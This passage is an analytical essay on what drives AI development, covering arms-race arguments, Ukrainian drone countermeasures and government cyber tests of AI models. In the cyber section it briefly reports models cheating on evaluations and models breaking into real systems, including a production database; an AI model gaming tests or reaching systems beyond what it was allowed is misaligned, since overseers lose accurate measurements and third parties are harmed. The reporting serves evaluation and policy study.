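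These objections apply least to blinding lasers. The lasers worked and some armies wanted them, but governments gave them up by agreement, although the existence of dazzlers made this easier. The giant bomb is equally good evidence against the strong version of the claim that technical possibility drives arms races, but it is weaker evidence of restraint because its owners had little reason to want it. The United States gave up biological weapons it had already stockpiled without a matching step by its rival, which shows that a state can do this but not that the rest of the world will follow. The nuclear aircraft and weather modification fail as counterexamples mainly because neither was clearly feasible.

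Any wider count is uncertain because records are scarce. Maas thinks this scarcity leads people to underestimate restraint, but secrecy can also hide weapons that states did build. In 1978, a historian relying on public documents would have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, though it still had a secret program.

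## What drives AI development: technical possibility, rivalry or money

Some of the people who built today's AI have explained their work much as weapon designers once did. In 2019 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the reporter Cade Metz that "technology happens because it is possible". Metz reported the remark in a 2023 profile for The New York Times, which NZ Herald (2023) reprinted. He wrote that Altman was paraphrasing Oppenheimer and had also compared OpenAI's ambition with that of the Manhattan Project. The nearest line commonly attributed to Oppenheimer is that people make deep discoveries in science because it is possible to make them, not because they are useful. Altman's remark is about technology, which somebody has to pay for and decide to release, whereas a discovery may need only a curious scientist.

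Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. At a conference in 2015, he said that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). For years he answered such questions with Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" designs, but The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* reported that he had stopped by 2023, when he left Google to warn about AI. Oppenheimer's remark helped explain why scientists stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb, but it did not explain why Truman ordered it. Curiosity may likewise explain why Hinton worked on neural networks for decades, but not why companies later spent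 hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

Altman has moved further from his old position. In a 2025 blog post quoted by TechRadar he still wrote "We are past the event horizon", referring to the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports that in September 2026 he said AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, though not stop, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". On 30 November he called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes OpenAI's statement that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. One company's refusal would make no difference if technology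 happened simply because it was possible.

*People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman published that day with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gives the company's account of what drives AI. It considers AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives, and argues that competition between companies drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in owning the most capable systems. The essay does not name technical possibility as a driver, although it says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

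### A civilian technology that helps to improve itself

Buzan argued that civilian progress keeps producing military options whether or not a defence ministry asks for them, and AI fits this description well. The New Yorker attributed the sudden success of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) after 2010 to large collections of data and cheap video-game processors rather than a major theoretical breakthrough. People who bought video games had paid for much of the hardware. Google later bought DeepMind, a British company that wanted to build general AI, reportedly for half a billion dollars. As a condition of the sale, DeepMind required that nobody use its work for espionage or defence.

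Given this history, military rivalry is unlikely to have started the present boom, but that does not mean technical possibility alone was enough. Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and about forty years passed before they worked well. Even experts could not tell what was about to become possible. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before computers could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs.

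Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, face the same uncertainty at much greater expense. A company often learns what a larger model can do only after paying to train it. Someone therefore has to commit the money before anyone knows whether the capability is feasible, much as Truman committed the United States to developing a hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to build one.

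Technical possibility would become a stronger explanation for AI development if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude finished its share instantly, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

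Cunningham and colleagues found in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research is not yet self-sustaining. As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers make a further improvement r times as large. If r is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which is 2. If r is 0.9, the total is 10. If r is 1 or more, the feedback is self-sustaining, because the total grows without limit and needs no further push from outside.

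Feedback below that threshold can only amplify effort from elsewhere, such as a company's research budget. But it can amplify that effort a great deal, and the step from 0.9 to 1 may be short. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in November that the technology could be close to improving itself without human involvement. Even then, the process would need chips and electricity, and their owners could refuse to supply them.

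### The contest with China

American officials describe AI as a contest with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because the United States had to keep its lead over China, and said "whoever wins AI, wins".

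The commission's recommendation came too late to have started the investment. Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019, and Altman had signed a deal for $10 billion more by January 2023. Official rivalry may still help keep the build-up going, for example by giving companies an argument against regulation.

The belief that there can be only one winner rests on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI that can do AI research lets the leader improve faster than anyone else, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons and defences, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its AI. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control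 reject that assumption but accept most of the other steps. Others expect AI to replace much human work without giving any state such an advantage.

The argument depends heavily on AI helping to advance AI research. As long as that feedback is too weak to sustain itself, a lead of a few months need not grow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention two more objections. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces, and other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. But a government that thinks the argument has even a modest chance of being right may decide it can't risk coming second.

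Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing the United States to superintelligence, since its leaders do not obviously talk or act that way, at least in public. The two countries also do not apply the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race to AI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Amadori and colleagues name Alibaba, along with Meta, among the established firms that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

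This evidence is reasonable but limited, because a secret programme would not show up in it. The Soviet Union publicly renounced biological weapons while expanding its work on them. China could also compete hard in chips, robots and industrial software without aiming for superintelligence, so the finding does not rule out rivalry. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. Governments have reacted this way before to weapons they only expected.

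### Who promotes the idea of a race

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology firms as "power brokers" in the US-China AI race. Rendall and colleagues cite their work to support the claim that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry, and for the risk that racing will increase secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a separate chapter he wrote alone, Ó hÉigeartaigh made the stronger claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

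In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His company would profit from both. Rendall and colleagues think that some people who talk this way believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. They compare the industry with earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competitive policies, and overstated foreign dangers. York said something similar about the people who came to his office to sell weapons, although he thought they were sincere. Companies' claims about foreign threats may still be true, but their interest in those claims is a reason to check them.

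### What the money explains

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware reported the figure after the companies' first-quarter results and said it was 77 per cent more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans again.

Revenue is growing fast too, though the figures are less certain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year, compared with just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together, these revenues are less than a fifth of the four companies' planned spending. The comparison is rough, because the four also sell AI services, some of their spending is unrelated to AI, and a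 data centre earns money for years. But spending on this scale makes sense only if investors expect far more revenue than AI brings in now.

Bostrom told The New Yorker in 2015 that a 1 per cent improvement to the program that recommends books on Amazon is worth a lot of money. When every improvement may be this profitable, companies put more effort into finding the next one. A missile designer with a slightly better guidance system had to persuade a government to buy it, whereas an AI company can sell a slightly better model to millions of customers.

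Commercial competition also affects when companies release what they have built. Hinton said in 2023 that Google had been careful not to release AI that might cause harm until Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. That threatened Google's main business, and Google then hurried to release the same kind of technology. Google and Meta had been building systems similar to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. The technology was therefore feasible for some time before a competitor's actions prompted Google to release its own version. This delay, though short, is evidence against the strong version of the technological imperative, as are the weapons that governments chose not to deploy.

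The people in charge are not necessarily motivated by money. Altman told Metz in 2023 that he held no stake in OpenAI and earned about $65,000 a year. Paul Graham, his longtime mentor, suggested that he might already be rich enough, or that "he likes power". But OpenAI still needed money. It started as a nonprofit, and Altman added a for-profit arm to raise the billions that its research required. People may enter AI out of curiosity, ambition or fear of what others will do with it, but only those who can attract investors can build the largest models.

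Rivalry and profit are easiest to tell apart as motives when they favor different decisions. The United States would keep its best chips at home if beating China came first, but it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race. Supporters of such sales have argued that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On that view, the sales would help the United States compete with China, but they also benefit Nvidia.

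In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for slower progress, despite what it might cost their companies, and the president refused because of China. NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that OpenAI also paused some of its own work that month and said this had a "real competitive cost". Rivalry between states therefore seems to matter more for whether the government will restrain AI than for why companies began to build it.

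### Why scholars dispute the term "arms race"

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the economy, while a nuclear warhead is only a weapon. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays, for example, is not trying to change the balance of military power. Many prefer the term "technology race". Some compare AI with contests for patents, in which the winner gains from being first, or with the Soviet-American space race, in which prestige was an important motive.

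The same scholars accept that an AI race can include an arms race in military applications. If two rival states build drones that select their own targets, each in response to the other, the ordinary definition applies. But one customer may use a model to write advertisements while another uses the same model to help plan air strikes, so spending on AI shows much less about military competition than spending on missiles did, and even missile spending was hard to interpret.

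The nuclear comparison fails in other ways too. Private companies do most frontier AI work, whereas governments ran the programmes that produced the bomb. AI software is also harder to detect than a reactor or a missile silo. Analysts argued for years about Soviet missile numbers, but they could at least photograph the silos. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities in this way, and that tests of them are often unreliable. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which is ahead. Experts also disagree much more about the dangers of AI than they did about what a nuclear weapon would do to a city.

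Hatz still allows that the comparison can be useful. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI can teach something if people understand why it would fail. Several researchers of the early nuclear period have drawn such lessons about secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and he expects that even a laboratory guarded as well as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals at a similar rate.

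### "If we do not, someone else will"

Hinton regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse it, according to Prakash (2023). He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Teller used a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1945. The argument is that someone else would build the same thing at about the same time, so one person's refusal would achieve nothing.

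The prediction is more convincing when many groups are doing similar work. WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* describes early neural network research as obscure and seemingly fruitless. When only a few people are pursuing an idea, losing one of them may delay it by years. By 2023 several well-funded companies were building similar systems, and any one of them was much easier to replace.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models overall. If every developer of closed models stopped and open developers kept up their present pace, open models would match today's best in about four months. If only one company stopped, the delay would be shorter, because other closed developers would continue and some of them are probably closer to the frontier than the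 open developers are. A company that was not in the lead would not delay the frontier at all by stopping.

But a gap measured while everyone is racing does not show how long the delay would be if the leaders stopped. Developers behind the frontier read the leaders' papers, copy methods that have worked, and sometimes train their own models on the answers of better ones. Without anyone to follow, they might slow down. However, if a leading company stopped, its researchers, investors and customers might move to its competitors and speed them up.

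A simple model combines these effects. Suppose the leaders would reach some new capability in T months, and the followers are L months behind. If the leaders stop, the followers have L + T months of progress to make. If they now work at s times their previous speed, then

delay = (L + T)/s − T

For a capability that the leaders would have reached in a year, with a gap of four months, the results are as follows.

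| Followers' speed after the leaders stop | Months until they reach the capability | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 125% of their previous speed | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Unchanged | 16 | 4 |
| 80% | 20 | 8 |
| 50% | 32 | 20 |

The delay ranges from under a month to nearly two years, although every row uses the same measured gap of four months. Nobody knows which speed is right, so we can't tell from Epoch's figure how much abstention would achieve. Test scores may also not reflect differences in reliability or specialised skills, so the true gap could be longer for some dangerous capabilities and shorter for others.

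The figure also does not measure how useful a delay would be. Four months could be enough to finish a safety test or repair a security flaw, though probably not to negotiate a treaty. It also matters who develops the capability next. Once someone releases an open model, nobody can recall the copies, so the same capability may be more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one whose owner can monitor it or switch it off.

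Metz reported in 2023 that many people at the leading AI laboratories believe they are in the best position to build the technology because they understand its dangers better than others do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the same reasoning to countries in 2024. He argued that a healthy American lead would give the country room to slow down later and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China would not attack to prevent an American monopoly, and that the American government would actually use its lead for safety. They doubt the second assumption because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. Several developers can also each believe they are the most careful, in which case all of them will build the technology.

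Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those projects could pay for as much computing as the companies now at the frontier, so the survey gives less support than it seems to for the claim that somebody will always go ahead. If one developer held back, the next leading model would probably come from a small group of others.

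Each company in a small group may be right that the others would build a system without it, even if the group could delay the system by stopping together. Suppose only five companies can build a certain system. Each can truthfully say that the other four would go ahead without it, but if all five stopped, nobody would build the system until a new competitor caught up. OpenAI comes close to admitting this in its November essay. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the essay's call for shared safety standards, so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

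## Attack and defence in today's AI: drones and cyber operations

Attackers and defenders already use AI against each other in drone warfare and in hacking. Each side now often takes months to counter the other's latest move. During the Cold War, countering a new missile or interceptor took years, and no war ever tested these weapons against each other. In Ukraine, the two armies test drones and countermeasures against each other every night, which gives unusually direct evidence on whether weapons appear because soldiers need them or because engineers can make them. However, the Russian and Ukrainian governments both have reasons to misreport the results.

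### Radio links, jammers and cables

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both flew hobby drones from the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, at first mainly to watch the enemy and drop grenades. By 2023 they were also attaching explosives to racing drones. The pilot of one of these first-person-view (FPV) drones watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio into a vehicle or trench. Because FPV drones cost around $500 each and Ukraine was short of artillery shells, its units used them on targets they would otherwise have shelled.

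The weak point was the radio link, because a jammer can drown out the signal and leave the pilot without a picture or control. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month. In February 2025 they estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their targets, with jamming as one cause among several. They also credited small drones with 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Drones can fail this often and still do most of the damage because they are cheap. If seven in ten fail, the drone cost of each arrival is about $1,700. The two researchers work for neither government, but they depend heavily on what Ukrainian soldiers tell them.

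In 2024, Russian units got round jamming by controlling drones through a thin optical fibre that unwound as they flew. The fibre carried commands and pictures, so there was no radio signal to jam. Russian units used these drones widely in the fighting in the Kursk region that began in August. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, but Ukrainian units soon adopted it too. The US Army had tested a missile guided through an optical fibre in the 1980s, but armies put fibre on cheap drones in large numbers only after jamming had made radio unreliable.

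Software was another answer to jamming, and it brought AI into the sequence. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone then tracks it and steers the last few hundred metres without the pilot. Both armies fielded such drones in growing numbers from 2024, using image-recognition methods and processors that came mostly from civilian industry. A person usually still chooses the target, although diplomats are negotiating over weapons that would choose targets themselves. Outsiders can't say how much the software improves hit rates, because most of the figures come from manufacturers.

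Defenders near the front have improved as well. Ukraine's General Staff claimed to have stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones that Russia launched between 29 October and 4 November 2026, about 91 per cent. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) pointed out that such a total does not establish whether the defence was efficient. The General Staff did not say how its units stopped the drones. A basic Molniya cost about $1,500 in May and a Lancet may cost $68,000, so whether the defence was cheap or expensive depends on the mix of drones and on what Ukraine fired at them.

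### Interceptors, and the jets that outran them

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities mainly with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on impact. The monthly total rose from around 400 before the summer of 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026, according to Kyle Glen, who monitors the drone campaign at the Centre for Information Resilience (The Kyiv Independent, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*). Glen is an independent researcher, but his counts come from the Ukrainian air force.

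Ukraine could not afford an imported air-defence missile for every Shahed, so its engineers turned FPV drones into interceptors. A typical interceptor costs about $2,300, while common estimates of a Shahed's price start at around $20,000. At that price, Ukraine could use eight interceptors on each Shahed and still spend less than Russia, not counting radars and crews. This reverses the cost ratio that favoured the attacker in the American debate over missile defence. Ukraine was soon stopping about 90 per cent of Shaheds, and the rate peaked at around 95 per cent.

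Russia responded with faster drones. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres an hour, while the jet-powered versions reach up to about 500. Russia launched around 450 of the faster drones in June 2026 and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*. Crews firing from the ground had as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute (Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*). Many of the jet-powered drones also carried antennas that resist jamming.

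Ukraine had expected the problem. *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that eight Ukrainian firms had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready, but combat showed that they were not. At a military test in early July, many of the new models were hard to control above 400 kilometres an hour, and some crashed into fields and forests. "We completely screwed up the initiative again," wrote Maksym Zhorin, the deputy commander of an army corps, in September.

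An interceptor slower than its target can still hit it by attacking head-on. An interceptor at 350 kilometres an hour and a jet at 450 approach each other at about 220 metres a second, so the gap shrinks by about 45 metres in the fifth of a second that a pilot needs to react. Developers therefore want software to calculate the meeting point and steer. A deputy air force commander told Reuters that both human pilots and automated guidance had already made head-on interceptions, but that the method needed more work before wide use. Meanwhile, Ukraine relied heavily on fighter aircraft, whose pilots were running short of missiles and sometimes had to use cannon.

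In October, the General Staff counted 6,473 Shaheds of all types and claimed to have shot down 4,859, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). It reported success rates of 89 per cent against propeller-driven models and 66 per cent against jets, which imply that about 3,900 were jets and that roughly 1,600 drones in total got through. In May, a rate of 95 per cent would have let through fewer than 400 of a larger total, although the two counts may not cover the same types. UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* put the claimed rate against jets at 77.4 per cent for the week of 22 to 28 November. If these figures are right, Ukraine had reversed part of the decline in its interception rate within a few months.

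Nobody outside the two armies can check these figures. The November total combines drones that Ukraine shot down with drones it "suppressed", for example by jamming, and it includes decoys. UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* quotes an aviation expert who claimed that Ukraine was stopping 95 to 99 per cent of conventional drones, well above the General Staff's figures. He also said that Russia hoped to build 3,000 jet drones a month by the end of the year, whereas Ukrainian intelligence had said in September that Russia was already doing so. The October launches suggest that production had reached that level or that Russia was using up stocks. A high interception rate also does not measure the damage, since one drone that hits a power station can matter more than fifty that hit fields.

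### Whether need or possibility came first

| Step | Battlefield problem | What engineers could already do |
|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drones, 2023 | Too few artillery shells | Build racing drones for hobbyists |
| Fibre-optic control, 2024 | Jamming | Guide a missile through a fibre (1980s) |
| Onboard guidance, from 2024 | Jamming near the target | Recognise images on a small, cheap processor |
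| Interceptor drones, mainly from 2025 | Thousands of Shaheds a month and few missiles | Build FPV drones in large numbers |
| Jet drones in large numbers, 2026 | Interceptors that stopped about nine Shaheds in ten | Fit a jet engine (Iran displayed a jet Shahed in 2023) |

In each of these cases the technology already existed, and the army adopted it on a large scale after the enemy's last successful move. Russia had jet-powered Shaheds within reach for more than two years, but launched them by the thousand only after propeller-driven ones had stopped getting through. This is the pattern we would expect from action-reaction, and it counts against the strong version of the technological imperative, in which a weapon is adopted because it is feasible, without any such prompt.

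Civilian technology still strongly influenced which options each army had. However great the need, neither could have built millions of drones without cheap cameras, motors and processors from consumer electronics. This fits the weak version of the claim, as does how quickly each side copied the other.

The table also lists only ideas that worked, so the sequence looks tidier than it was. President Zelensky said that more than 60 Ukrainian companies were working on ways to stop jet drones and that only a handful had shown results. Like the people who once brought York their weapon proposals, the eight firms that announced finished interceptors were selling a solution to a threat they had correctly foreseen. In this war, though, buyers could see within months if a weapon did not work.

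### What AI models can do in cyber tests

The best evidence on hacking by AI comes from tests that governments and companies run on new models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the cyber tasks a model can complete alone by how long they would take a human expert. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, meaning that it succeeds four times out of five on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

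In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or growth of nearly six times a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

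The 4.7 months is a rough figure. Leaving out any one model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but only six tasks in the collection last eight hours or more, and for most tasks AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long people would take. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, so AISI could no longer use them to measure how much better it was. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, which makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do.

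AISI also builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, on which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). In May, a later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

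Ten attempts is a small sample, so the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still have achieved at least six of the nine completions about 18 per cent of the time. The later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

Neither network had anyone defending it. Later tests were harder. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, sets them challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier.

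On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for "Zero Energy", a simulated network with stronger security and no route deliberately left open by its builders. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical cost of a success as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are general-purpose models, so this capability could appear without an army ordering a weapon, which fits Buzan's account.

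The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's standard protections, and no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Real networks are often untidier than the simulation and can be less secure.

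Success counts also need checking because a model may sometimes pass by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. But models have also broken into real systems. OpenAI admitted that its models had reached a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Anthropic's models breached other organisations (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). These incidents led to pauses in AI work. They show that models can succeed outside simulations, but not how often an attack on a well-defended target would succeed.

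### Why more effort can help attackers first

The same models that attack networks can find flaws for defenders to repair. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that when both sides increase their effort in the same proportion, attackers often gain at first and defenders later. An army with few troops leaves gaps along its border, and a larger invading force can get through them. Once the defender has enough troops to hold every point in strength, the invader has nowhere easy to attack, even if its army has grown just as much.

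Software flaws behave similarly in their model. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and suppose the attacker finds A of them and the defender D. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has not found. Suppose there are 100 flaws, each side finds a share f, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker is then left with 100f(1 − f). At f = 0.1 each side finds 10 flaws, about one of them is the same, and the attacker keeps 9. At f = 0.5 it keeps 25. At f = 0.9 it finds 90, but the defender has repaired nine-tenths of those, so it is back to 9. Better tools for both sides therefore make the defender less safe until each finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

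The result depends on the defender repairing flaws promptly. If it repairs only a share r of the flaws it has found before the attacker can use them, the attacker is left with 100f(1 − rf) usable flaws.

| Share each side finds | All repaired in time | 80% repaired in time | 50% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |

If half the repairs are made in time (r = 0.5), the attacker's total keeps rising until f = 1. The total starts to fall, in the defender's favour, only if r is above 0.5. If r is only slightly above 0.5, the fall starts late and is small.

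How many repairs count as "in time" depends on the attacker's speed too. Suppose both sides find a flaw on the same day, and each has a constant chance of finishing its work on any day after that. The defender then finishes first with probability

r = attacker's average time ÷ (attacker's average time + defender's average time)

If the attacker needs 10 days on average and the defender 30, r is 25 per cent. If AI cuts the attacker's average to one day and the defender still takes 30, r drops to about 3 per cent. The defender would then have to finish in six hours on average to raise r to 80 per cent. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days.

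Garfinkel and Dafoe also simplified by treating the two searches as independent and assuming that no new flaws appear in the meantime. But two sides using similar AI models may find many of the same flaws, which would help a defender that repairs them quickly. Software also changes constantly, so a defender has to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

The pattern does not hold for every kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected growth to keep favouring the attacker with missiles, because each interceptor has some chance of missing. If Ukraine sends one interceptor after each drone and 70 per cent of them hit, 300 of 1,000 drones get through. With 10,000 drones, 3,000 get through, even though the defence has also grown tenfold. They thought defensive drones might one day be numerous enough to fill the air around a target, and so shift the advantage to defence, but they called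 this far from certain. It would be harder still for Ukraine, which has to protect a whole country.

### Early access, restricted release and repair

If better tools help attackers first, an obvious response is to give defenders the tools before anyone else. Suppose each side finds 10 of the 100 flaws, and a new model would let either side find 50. If both get the model at once, the number of flaws that only the attacker has found rises from 9 to 25. If only the defender gets it, that number falls to 10 × 0.5, or 5. Once the attacker catches up and finds 50, the number rises to 25 if the defender is still at 50, but stays at 5 if the defender has reached 90. A long enough head start can therefore carry the defender past the dangerous middle stage.

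In April 2026, Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old. It did not release the model to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let selected technology companies use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own products (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). A week later, OpenAI expanded a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

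These cases of restraint are better evidence against the strong version than a bomb nobody wanted, because the capability works and many customers would pay for it. The restraint is only partial, since the companies kept developing the models and sharing them with chosen users. It also causes little delay when others are close behind. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" within weeks of Mythos Preview.

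Open models also limit the delay. In July, AISI found that the leading open models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. Haigh expects open models to reach cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027.

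There is some evidence that defenders have used the time. Two British government pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems by October. But the effect on security depends on how many flaws those systems contain, which nobody knows. Fixing 1,000 would remove half of them if there were 2,000, but only 1 per cent if there were 100,000. The figure also doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many of them an attacker would have found. Anthropic's thousands of discoveries are even harder to interpret, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker repairs it and users install the repair.

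The British government wants to automate the repair of software flaws as well as their detection. Its planned "Cyber Shield" would start by finding weaknesses at machine speed and fix them in a later stage (ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*). That order is understandable, since an AI system that changes a hospital's software by itself could do damage, and the NCSC says it needs AI reliable enough for owners to authorise such changes. But if attackers' tools improve at the same pace, the earlier table suggests that finding more flaws brings little safety until automated repair works.

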